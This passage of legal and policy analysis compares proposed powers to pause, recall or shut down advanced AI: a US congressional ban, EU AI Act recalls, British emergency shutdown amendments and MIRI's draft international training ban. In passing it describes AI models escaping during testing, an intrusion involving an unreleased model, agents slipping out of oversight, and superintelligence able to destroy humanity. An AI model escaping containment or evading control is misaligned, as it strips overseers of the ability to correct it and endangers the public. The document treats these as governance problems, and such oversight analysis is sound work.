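If a ban or pause is written into a statute, each member of Congress has to vote for or against it. In June 2026, by contrast, the public had to piece together from leaks and statements why the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic. An official can also single out a company that has criticised the president. A general threshold, such as a limit of 10²⁵ operations, leaves less room for favouritism because it applies to every company, including the president's friends.

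Congress also does not need the evidence an agency needs. Germany's constitutional court let parliament close reactors without new findings of danger, and American courts similarly defer to Congress on general economic legislation. A developer could not challenge the pause itself as arbitrary and capricious, because that standard applies to agencies. It also could not demand a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that people affected by a general rule have no individual right to be heard before the government adopts it, and that their protection lies in their power over those who make the rule.

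That protection is fairly strong for AI companies, which can afford lobbyists, but weaker for a future start-up or for a patient who might benefit from a drug that a better model would help discover. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and speaks hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but he and his colleagues would have to judge in a single vote which breakthroughs need a system above the threshold.

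The companies might get no compensation either. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe claimed payment for moratoria that stopped them from building for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban on building does not automatically require compensation, though it suggested that a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. An AI developer would have to show how heavy its loss was and what it could reasonably have expected when it invested. Since the industry's own leaders have asked for regulation, the developer would find it hard to claim that a pause was unforeseeable.

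Reversing a ban would also be difficult. Congress would have to pass a repeal, which normally requires 60 Senate votes to end debate, and the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. A minority could therefore keep the ban in force after most voters had changed their minds. This is a reason to permanently ban only things that people are very unlikely to want later. An uncontrollable superintelligence is a more plausible candidate than a system that merely exceeds people at most tasks, because engineers might learn to control the latter.

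Several employees of AI companies support the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But Scholz says a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of calling for a permanent one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call he wanted a "more measured approach".

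### A pause that only officials can end

The vote in Congress would start the pause, but when it ended would depend on how quickly the president nominated a secretary, whether the Senate confirmed the nominee, and when the department finished its rules. Any one of the president, the Senate, and the department could turn a temporary pause into an indefinite ban by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an order lapses if the secretary misses the deadline.

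Such a pause can last for decades. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. The commission has never made that finding, so a condition that sounded temporary has blocked construction ever since. Some Californians are content with the result, but the ban has lasted longer than legislators who voted only for a delay intended.

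The condition about staffing is also risky. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. Presidents and senators had failed to fill the vacancies, though nobody had voted to close the board, and thousands of appeals accumulated. Employees could do little about this, and AI developers waiting for approval from a new department might be in the same position.

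A president who opposed the pause could end it too early by filling the department quickly and issuing weak rules. Those rules might satisfy the bill's words "clear rules" without making anyone safer. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he remains in office until January 2029. Even if the new Democratic Congress overrode his veto, he would appoint the people who decided when the pause ended.

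Courts could correct only part of this. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge order an agency to take a required action it has unreasonably delayed, but when a statute sets no deadline, judges often tolerate delays of several years. A judge can also order officials to issue rules without telling them what the rules should be. If a court later found the first set of rules unlawful, the ruling might restore the pause, unless the bill provided otherwise.

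Congress could set a deadline for the department's rules and require itself to vote on whether to continue the halt if the department missed it. If the halt instead ended or continued automatically, a president who wanted that outcome could get it by stalling. A vote would make members take responsibility for the result. The law would need to force the vote, because Congress easily avoids one. The National Emergencies Act requires each chamber to consider every six months whether an emergency should continue, and Congress ignored that duty for decades.

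### Refused charters and destroyed models

Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release describes a hearing, an appeal or a deadline for deciding an application. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, whose general rules apply unless a statute replaces them, an agency must decide on a licence within a reasonable time. Before withdrawing a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, but it can skip both if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A department created to prevent catastrophes could often invoke the safety exception.

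A developer could challenge a final refusal in court under arbitrary-and-capricious review, but a refusal is harder to correct than a halt order. A developer can restart its model the same day a judge suspends a halt order, but suspending a refusal does not grant approval, and working without approval remains a crime. A judge could order the department to approve a model, but courts almost never do this when the decision involves technical discretion. Interim relief, which already failed Pfizer in the European antibiotic case, would therefore be nearly useless under a charter system. Even a final victory usually sends the application back to the agency for a new decision.

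The department could also in effect refuse a model by asking for more tests. This may be worse for an applicant than an outright refusal, because there is no final decision to challenge. A statutory deadline would help, as would requiring the department to explain any extension in writing. Approving models automatically when the deadline passed would be dangerous, because an overworked department might then let through the systems that Congress wanted it to examine.

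The First Amendment might require further safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that a state board approve films before anyone could show them. The Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a judge must rule promptly. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. If it does, a charter system that makes the developer prove its case would fail that test. A licence aimed at what a model can do, such as help build a weapon, probably regulates a product rather than speech. But a department that refused approval because of a model's political answers would be a censor under any view.

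Closing a company should require more safeguards than refusing one application. National banks also depend on a federal charter, which the Comptroller of the Currency can terminate after a money-laundering conviction. But the statute requires a hearing first, and the Comptroller must consider whether the managers knew of the crime and whether the local community would lose banking services. The same safeguards would suit a power to close AI companies, which might have thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

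Destroying a model is the measure that most needs a prior hearing. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed officials to destroy property without one. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), it held that inspectors could destroy food they thought had rotted, because the owner could sue afterward if they were wrong. A model that took months and a great deal of money to train would be harder to replace with damages than a shipment of poultry, and deleting it might also destroy the evidence of whether it had been dangerous. In most cases, the department could disconnect a model immediately, seal the weights and let a judge decide whether to delete them. The exception would be a system that officials had good reason to think nobody could contain or protect from theft.

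### What Congress may leave to the department

The Constitution bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to someone else, but the Supreme Court enforces this nondelegation rule leniently. It asks whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power, and has found one missing only twice, both times in 1935.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court reaffirmed that test by six votes to three. The case concerned fees that pay for telephone and internet service in poor and rural areas. The majority asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and found enough guidance in the statute's description of which services to support. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, would have required Congress to decide more itself.

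The Sanders and Casar bill would probably pass the majority's test. Its policy is to prevent superintelligence and make advanced AI safe, and the computing threshold limits which systems need approval. The Court has accepted vaguer instructions, such as to license broadcasters in the "public interest". But it expects Congress to give more guidance when it gives an agency more power, and few agencies have been able to decide whether a whole industry may develop its next product. "Safe and secure" alone would be a weak standard for that decision. The bill would be more likely to survive a court challenge, and easier for voters to understand, if Congress stated how much risk a charter holder may create.

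A power to prohibit is more serious when violators can go to prison, although an official may sometimes decide what counts as a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The justices relied on the specific factors the attorney general had to consider, and noted that a defendant could challenge the ban at trial. An AI law that made it a crime to run a system the department had prohibited should also let defendants challenge the prohibition at trial.

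The major questions doctrine is a smaller obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in that majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

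Both cases concerned officials who claimed a large power under wording that did not plainly grant it. A statute that expressly lets a department refuse charters and disconnect models avoids that problem. The doctrine would still matter if the department stretched that power, for example by using its authority over advanced AI to restrict the construction of all data centres. A court would probably ask where Congress had authorised that. This is a useful democratic check because officials who want more power have to ask for it openly.

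Judges would also have the last word on what the law means. For forty years they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves. A court would therefore decide whether "most domains" means most kinds of paid work or most academic subjects, unless Congress expressly gave the department power to define the phrase. The department would still largely decide whether a particular model exceeds people in those domains, because the Court said in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that judges should defer substantially to agencies on technical and factual judgements. *Loper Bright* thus gives a developer a real chance to argue that a law does not cover its model, but little help in disputing a test result.

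### Who can dismiss the head

The president can dismiss the head of a cabinet department at any time. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that an AI regulator in the cabinet could become politicised, and the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes that fear reasonable. A president who thought the ban was a mistake could also weaken enforcement by appointing a secretary who would never rule that a system is superintelligent.

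The traditional American remedy is a commission whose members come from both parties, serve staggered terms, and can be dismissed by the president only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it refused to allow the same protection for an agency led by one person, holding that the president must be able to dismiss the bureau's director at will.

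*Trump v. Slaughter* then challenged the protection for commissions. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 without accusing her of misconduct, and his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, and heard arguments that December. In an earlier order on other dismissals, it had suggested that the Federal Reserve was different because of its unusual structure and history. A new AI commission would not have that history. Congress would be unwise to rely on dismissal rules to insulate a halt power from the president.

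Independence also weakens democratic accountability. If a commission with protected members halted a popular product, voters could not remove those responsible at the next election. The president could also disclaim responsibility if the commission approved a model that later caused a disaster. This objection is stronger for a body that decides how much risk a country should accept than for one that sets telephone charges.

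The better design is probably a department that answers to the president but must disclose the facts behind its decisions. Congress could require an independent scientific finding before any refusal or halt, require that as much of it be published as security allows, and make the secretary explain any departure from it. The Clean Air Act already requires the Environmental Protection Agency to explain any important difference between a proposed air quality standard and its scientific committee's advice. The Sanders and Casar bill would create an advisory board of experts, which could make these findings if the law required the department to respond to them.

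An advisory board is also vulnerable to politics. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed every member of the clean air committee. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the National Academies, which are private institutions, nominate the experts, and by barring the department from refusing a charter while the board had no quorum. But the second rule would not stop a president who wanted to approve a dangerous model, so approvals would also need the board's finding.

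## The European Commission's power over AI models and a British shutdown proposal

The European Commission already has a power of the kind the American bills would create. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model throughout the European Union. Britain has no equivalent, but in 2026 members of both Houses of Parliament proposed one for emergencies.

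### How the Commission can remove a model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer. The companies that put systemic-risk models on the market, which the Act calls "providers", must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

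The Commission's powers become more intrusive in three steps:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, either because the documents did not settle whether the provider was complying or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the European AI Board, on which each member state has one representative. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts.
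3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A panel of independent scientists can start this process by sending the AI Office an alert, with its facts and reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at European level. The Commission may then investigate, but does not have to. Although the Commission selects the panel's members, they must be independent of AI providers, so they have less reason to keep quiet than the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, whose clients are the companies they check.

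Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", while a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this means the Commission needs more evidence to demand a better safeguard than to take the model off the market. A court would probably correct this through the general European rule of proportionality, but it would have been better for the legislature to state the condition for a recall in the article.

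Unlike an order under the FRONTIER Act, a recall would also have no time limit. It would last until the Commission lifted it or a court annulled it.

The procedural rights, which Article 94 takes from a 2019 regulation on product safety checks, are stronger. The Commission must state its exact grounds, tell the provider how to challenge the decision, and normally give it at least ten working days to respond beforehand. If the matter is too urgent, the Commission must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Anthropic had no such rights against the American export-control letter.

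The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it acts. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Such an agreement would resemble the promises Anthropic made in June, but it would require a formal decision, which others could examine and challenge.

### Fines and the limits of court review

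The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently disobeys an Article 93 measure. Article 101 caps the fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission cannot disconnect a model itself, and Article 101 does not let it impose the daily penalties it can use in competition cases. A rich company could pay the fine and leave its model on sale, though the Commission would probably fine it again.

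European judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so they may replace the Commission's judgement with their own and cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This power does not extend to the recall, on which they would be as deferential as they were in *Pfizer*. Judges would therefore review the fine more closely than the recall, although losing the European market might cost a developer far more.

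A developer that ignores a recall may be unable to dispute it once the Commission imposes a fine, because European courts generally treat an individual decision as final if the company it addresses does not challenge it in time. The courts allow challenges to any act with binding legal effects, and the threat of a fine makes a recall binding in practice. A lawyer might still argue that nobody can sue over a recall, because Article 93 describes the Commission as "requesting" measures.

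### Control of the market and control of development

The Commission can keep a finished model from European customers, but Article 93 of the AI Act does not expressly authorize it to stop a training run. Article 2(8) also excludes from the Act research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market.

The Act still affects training indirectly. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so they will often know this before training ends. Providers must also reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development, and under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, these duties cover the model's whole life from the start of its main training run. An official could cite these duties to demand a pause in training as a way of reducing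 risk. If the company had not yet sold the model, the exclusion in Article 2(8) would make that demand hard to defend.

The rules on internal use are less clear. The Act's introductory text exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises staff meetings is exempt. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for the company's products, or designs its next model, is much harder to classify. The company could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, the Commission could argue that the product now depends on it, and no court has settled the question.

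The model in the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased, so the Commission would have had nothing to withdraw from the market. A regulator concerned with dangers to customers can wait until a product has customers, but control of the market would come too late to stop a system from escaping during testing.

A recall would also apply only in the European Union, so customers elsewhere could keep using the model. This reduces both the harm of a mistaken recall and the protection a justified one offers, because someone outside the EU could still use the model to attack a European hospital. A recall would do even less against a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can retrieve the copies.

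Developers can also avoid a regulator's powers by keeping their models out of its market. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Smith blames regulation, but Britain has no law like the AI Act, which suggests that something else contributes. Even so, a threat of recall gives companies another reason to release elsewhere first.

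### The first months of enforcement

No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 is publicly known from the first months of the Commission's powers. The Commission could still have several inquiries open without the public knowing, because these articles do not require it to announce the earlier steps of requesting information or evaluating a model.

The rules had applied to new models for a year before the Commission could enforce them. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Commission said it would assess signatories mainly on whether they followed the code. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Fable 5 was released too late to qualify for this grace period.

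A slow start is reasonable for a regulator that still has to build expertise. But the Commission's first recall will probably also be the first test of what "necessary and appropriate" means, and both sides will have to argue over that meaning while the model is offline.

### A hypothetical recall

Suppose a company releases a model in Europe, and the scientific panel warns that the model gives people real help in making biological weapons. The AI Office informs the Board, demands the company's test results and runs its own evaluation. The company disputes the findings. The Commission gives it ten working days to make its case and then orders a recall.

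The company can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision. Filing the case does not suspend the recall, so the company also asks the court's president for interim relief. Recent cases against the Commission over its regulation of large online platforms give an idea of how long this might take.

| Stage | Likely time | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for suing | Two months and ten days after the company receives the decision | The general rule |
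| Ruling on interim relief | About three months | TikTok's owner ByteDance (2024) and Amazon (2023) |
| Judgment under the fast-track procedure | About eight months | ByteDance (2024) |
| Judgment under the ordinary procedure | A year and a half to more than two years | Amazon (2025) |
| Appeal on points of law | Another year or more | The Court of Justice hears these |

In an extreme case, the president can suspend a decision within days, before the Commission has answered. Otherwise, the company must show that it has a serious argument, that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Lost income usually does not count as irreparable, because money can replace it later. Like Pfizer, the company would need to show a threat to its existence or lasting damage to its market share.

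A company the size of Google could hardly show that its survival was at stake. A smaller developer with one product could, but it would still have to win on the third condition. In September 2023 Amazon persuaded the General Court's president to suspend a duty to publish details of its advertising. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that decision six months later, accepting that Amazon might suffer irreparable harm but giving priority to the aims of the legislation. A plausible warning about biological weapons would almost certainly outweigh such harm too, so the developer would probably have to wait for judgment.

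Even on the eight-month timetable, a ruling may come after a frontier model's commercial life has ended. If the company won, the Commission would have to comply with the judgment but could order a new recall with better reasons. The company could claim damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law and, like Artegodan, might get nothing.

Customers would be in an even weaker position. A business can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it shows that the decision concerns it directly and individually, and the courts rarely accept this from an ordinary user. A hospital that had built its records system on the model would have to rely on the developer to sue.

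On the European timetable, a court challenge can therefore correct a bad rule for the future, but it is unlikely to succeed in time to save a particular model. An expiry date would help, as it would have with the virginiamycin ban. The legislature could also require the General Court to use its fast-track procedure.

### Who can hold the Commission to account

Voters choose the Commission only indirectly. National leaders propose its president, whom the European Parliament elects, and the Parliament then approves the commissioners as a group. The Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission, by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. It has never done so, although the Commission led by Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 when dismissal looked likely. Few members would dismiss an entire Commission over one mistaken recall.

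Parliament can question the responsible commissioner and hold hearings, but neither it nor the member states can cancel a recall. The AI Office consults the member states' representatives on the Board before it evaluates a model and informs them of the measures it takes, but they have no vote on those measures. The ban on virginiamycin was more accountable in this respect, because national ministers had voted for it.

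Parliament and the Council have more control over the scope of the power. The Commission can change the computing threshold, but either body can block the change within three months, and either can revoke the Commission's authority to make such changes. Removing the recall power itself would be harder, because normally only the Commission can propose European legislation, so it would have to propose removing its own power.

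The strongest check may be the right of Parliament, the Council or any member state to challenge a Commission decision in court without showing that it is personally affected. This right comes from the EU treaties, and the AI Act does not mention it. If the Commission recalled a model made by the French company Mistral, France could sue in its own name. A government could also take up the case of customers who could not go to court themselves. But it could argue only that the recall was unlawful, not that it was unwise.

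The Commission's distance from elections has some advantages. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a president or prime minister who has quarrelled with a developer cannot simply order a recall. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why this protection matters. But independence works as a safeguard only if outsiders can see what the Commission decided, and Article 93 does not require it to publish a recall decision. A duty to publish the reasons, with dangerous details removed, would add little burden.

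### The British amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules on protecting essential services such as energy and health from cyberattacks. In *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed adding a clause to the bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. His eleven co-sponsors were seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. ControlAI supported the clause, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

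A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that the use or operation of an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a "catastrophic risk". That term covered a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

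This trigger is narrower than its supporters suggested. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, said publicly that the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But a minister could have acted only after an AI system had helped to compromise a network, so the clause would not have covered a dangerous project before it interfered with anyone's computers. The clause would also have done little about models running abroad, because a British minister has no practical way to switch off a data centre in Texas.

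Once the trigger was met, the power was very broad. The clause did not require the minister to try disabling the AI system before closing the data centre, which may serve thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous system. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Sobel, introducing his clause, quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation".

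The House of Commons debated the clause along with many others on 16 June 2026. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* does not list a vote on the clause, and the Bill went to the House of Lords without it.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then tabled a revised version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. He called it a "vital safety net" and a democratically accountable way to stop a runaway system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The new wording, published in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extended the duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale. Anyone who failed to prepare for a shutdown could go to prison for up to two years. The revision also changed the trigger to cover any AI system operating from a data centre.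 Sobel's version covered only systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it might have missed an unreleased agent that escaped from a test.

The peers' clause does not seem to have reached the final Bill either. When MPs returned to the Bill in the autumn, the new AI provision they considered was about gathering information.

### Notice, reasons and the High Court

Both versions required the minister to report a shutdown to Parliament, with reasons, within seven days, and to try to arrange a debate in each House soon afterwards. This is faster than anything in the AI Act. But Parliament would not have had to vote, and the clause set no end date for the shutdown. Before reopening, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

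The clause would also have left much of the detail to ministers. They could have created the shutdown power through regulations, which Parliament can normally approve or reject but not amend.

Companies had more limited rights than press reports implied. Computer Weekly wrote that operators would get as much notice as possible and could go to the High Court. Sobel's text required the minister to give written notice and reasons only after acting, as soon as reasonably practicable. This requirement and the right to apply to the High Court were attached to a second power, which let officials close premises or turn off systems if they suspected that an operator had broken the rules on preparing for a shutdown. Neither protection expressly applied to the main power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

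The Lords version made this worse, apparently by accident. Peers added a subsection on criminal penalties without updating all the cross-references, so the duty to give notice referred to the penalties subsection, which gave officials no power to close anything. Parliamentary drafters would have caught the error before the clause became law.

Where the High Court route applied, the judge could make any order he or she thought fit, including cancelling or changing the requirements, adding new ones or awarding compensation. By contrast, a judge reviewing a European recall can annul it but cannot change it.

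A company facing the main shutdown power could still have asked for ordinary judicial review, which covers ministers' decisions even when a statute does not mention it. *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) suggests the courts would take such a case seriously. In 2009 the Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank because of its alleged links to nuclear weapons. The Supreme Court quashed the order because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand and had not justified singling it out when other banks presented the same risk. A developer could use both arguments if a minister closed its model and left similar ones running. But the judgment came more than three and a half years after the order.

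British courts can also partly address the problem of secret evidence. In some national security cases, the judge can examine material that the company may not see, and a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate challenges it on the company's behalf. This is much better than hearing only the government's side. But the advocate usually cannot discuss the material with the company after seeing it, and might miss a technical mistake without help from the engineers who built the model.

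### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and advises the government, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that the institute cannot force a developer to hand over a model or fix a danger. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had no power to order AI companies to be transparent, so he asked them to be and offered the institute's help with independent evaluations.

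Lord Clement-Jones proposed another amendment to change this. It would have let the institute set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them, and require a provider to suspend or restrict one that failed. The institute could have used these powers only when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. Ministers would have had to write rules on notice, representations and appeals, but could have decided what those rules said. Lord Tarassenko also sought statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

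A reasonable argument against turning the institute into a regulator is that companies might show it less if it could use what it learned to close them down. Ritchie takes this seriously, but concludes that Britain should create a separate regulator and limit what the two bodies share. That would protect the institute's access, though the regulator would have to obtain its own evidence. He also thinks voluntary access may fail when the government needs it most, because a developer with a dangerous model has the strongest reason to refuse access.

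The government chose a more limited power. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Two critics disagree about how broad the power is, though neither describes a power to halt a model. Smith thinks it gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament has too little time to examine it. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it is too narrow. He says it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but would not cover the near misses that give the earliest warning. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

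Another set of government amendments came closer to a shutdown power but attracted less attention. They would let a minister, on national security grounds, order providers of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a particular supplier's products. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. A minister could use it to make hospitals and power companies stop using a named AI model, but others could keep using it.

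The minister would normally have to consult the supplier first and give the customer reasons, but could skip both if national security required it. The minister could also forbid the customer to reveal that the order existed. A developer might then lose its most important British customers without learning why, and could not easily challenge an order it did not know about. Sobel's shutdown power was far more drastic, but Parliament would have learned of its use within a week.

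## An international body with power to stop AI training

A European recall or an American ban cannot stop a training run in Shenzhen, so some supporters of a halt want an international body that could prohibit dangerous training everywhere. One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe.

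Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They admit that governments lack the political will to sign such an agreement, and they describe many of its numbers as guesses.

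### Limits on training

The draft's main rules depend on how many computing operations a developer uses.

| Computing operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the training in advance |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ to retrain a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than that. People could keep using those models but could not change them much. The coalition's technical staff could grant exceptions for activities they considered safe, such as medical technology.

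A developer whose training run needs approval would have to give the staff supervised access to all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. A French company would therefore need permission from two foreign governments that French voters cannot remove. The staff could also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until they thought it was safe to continue. The draft gives the developer no hearing, no right to reasons and no appeal against a refusal or a pause. The developer could only ask its own government to complain.

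The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would assume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation was building such a system, so inspectors would not have to prove it. This would make the ban easier to enforce, but it would treat a university that miscounted its computing operations the same way as a secret government project. The draft does not explain how the university could rebut the assumption.

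### Chips and researchers

Governments would have 120 days to bring every large cluster of AI chips into facilities open to inspection. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre. Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously, perhaps with devices that let the coalition's governing council disable them remotely. If the technical staff decided they could not verify how a data centre was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off, even if the chips only ran existing services.

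Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could take control of chips under its constitutional power to seize private property for public purposes, provided it compensates the owners. An American owner could sue for that compensation but could not get the chips turned back on by winning the suit.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers get the same results with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Ordinary computers might eventually be enough, and inspectors could not monitor them all.

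The agreement would prohibit research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Nobody could fund, teach or publish it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, governments could track where they worked, and auditors from both countries could work inside some organisations. Researchers could ask the coalition's research division to clarify or change which research was prohibited, but they could not appeal if it refused.

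In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face a First Amendment challenge. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether it could keep such ideas secret.

### Two governments and no end date

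An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition. It would appoint a director-general to lead the technical staff for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss that person at any time. The council could act only if both members agreed, and either could veto a decision by the staff.

In an emergency, the director-general could immediately tighten the limits on training, chips or research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This is a good safeguard, like the expiry of provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act, but the draft does not stop the director-general from reissuing the same change once it lapses.

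The basic ban would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might lift it once researchers had spent years successfully making AI systems behave as intended, which could take decades. But the articles do not include that condition, and either government could keep the ban in place by refusing to relax it. If American voters elected a president who wanted to resume training, that president would have to get China's consent or leave the agreement.

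Other members would have even less control. The council could amend the agreement without their votes, and would only have to invite them to a review conference every three years. But an amendment to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only countries that ratify it. If India's parliament approved the AI agreement, the council could later impose stricter limits on India without any Indian having voted for them.

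### Disputes, force and withdrawal

Only member governments could start a dispute. The accused government would have five days to explain itself, and the council could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. The articles provide no court or arbitrator. Because the council must decide unanimously, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves.

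Either the United States or China could also block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to detect what a blocked inspection would have found.

Any member with credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the limits could use force to stop them. The member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never joined. The attack would have to be necessary, proportionate and, except in an emergency, a last resort. The attacker would also have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China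 could veto criticism of its own actions.

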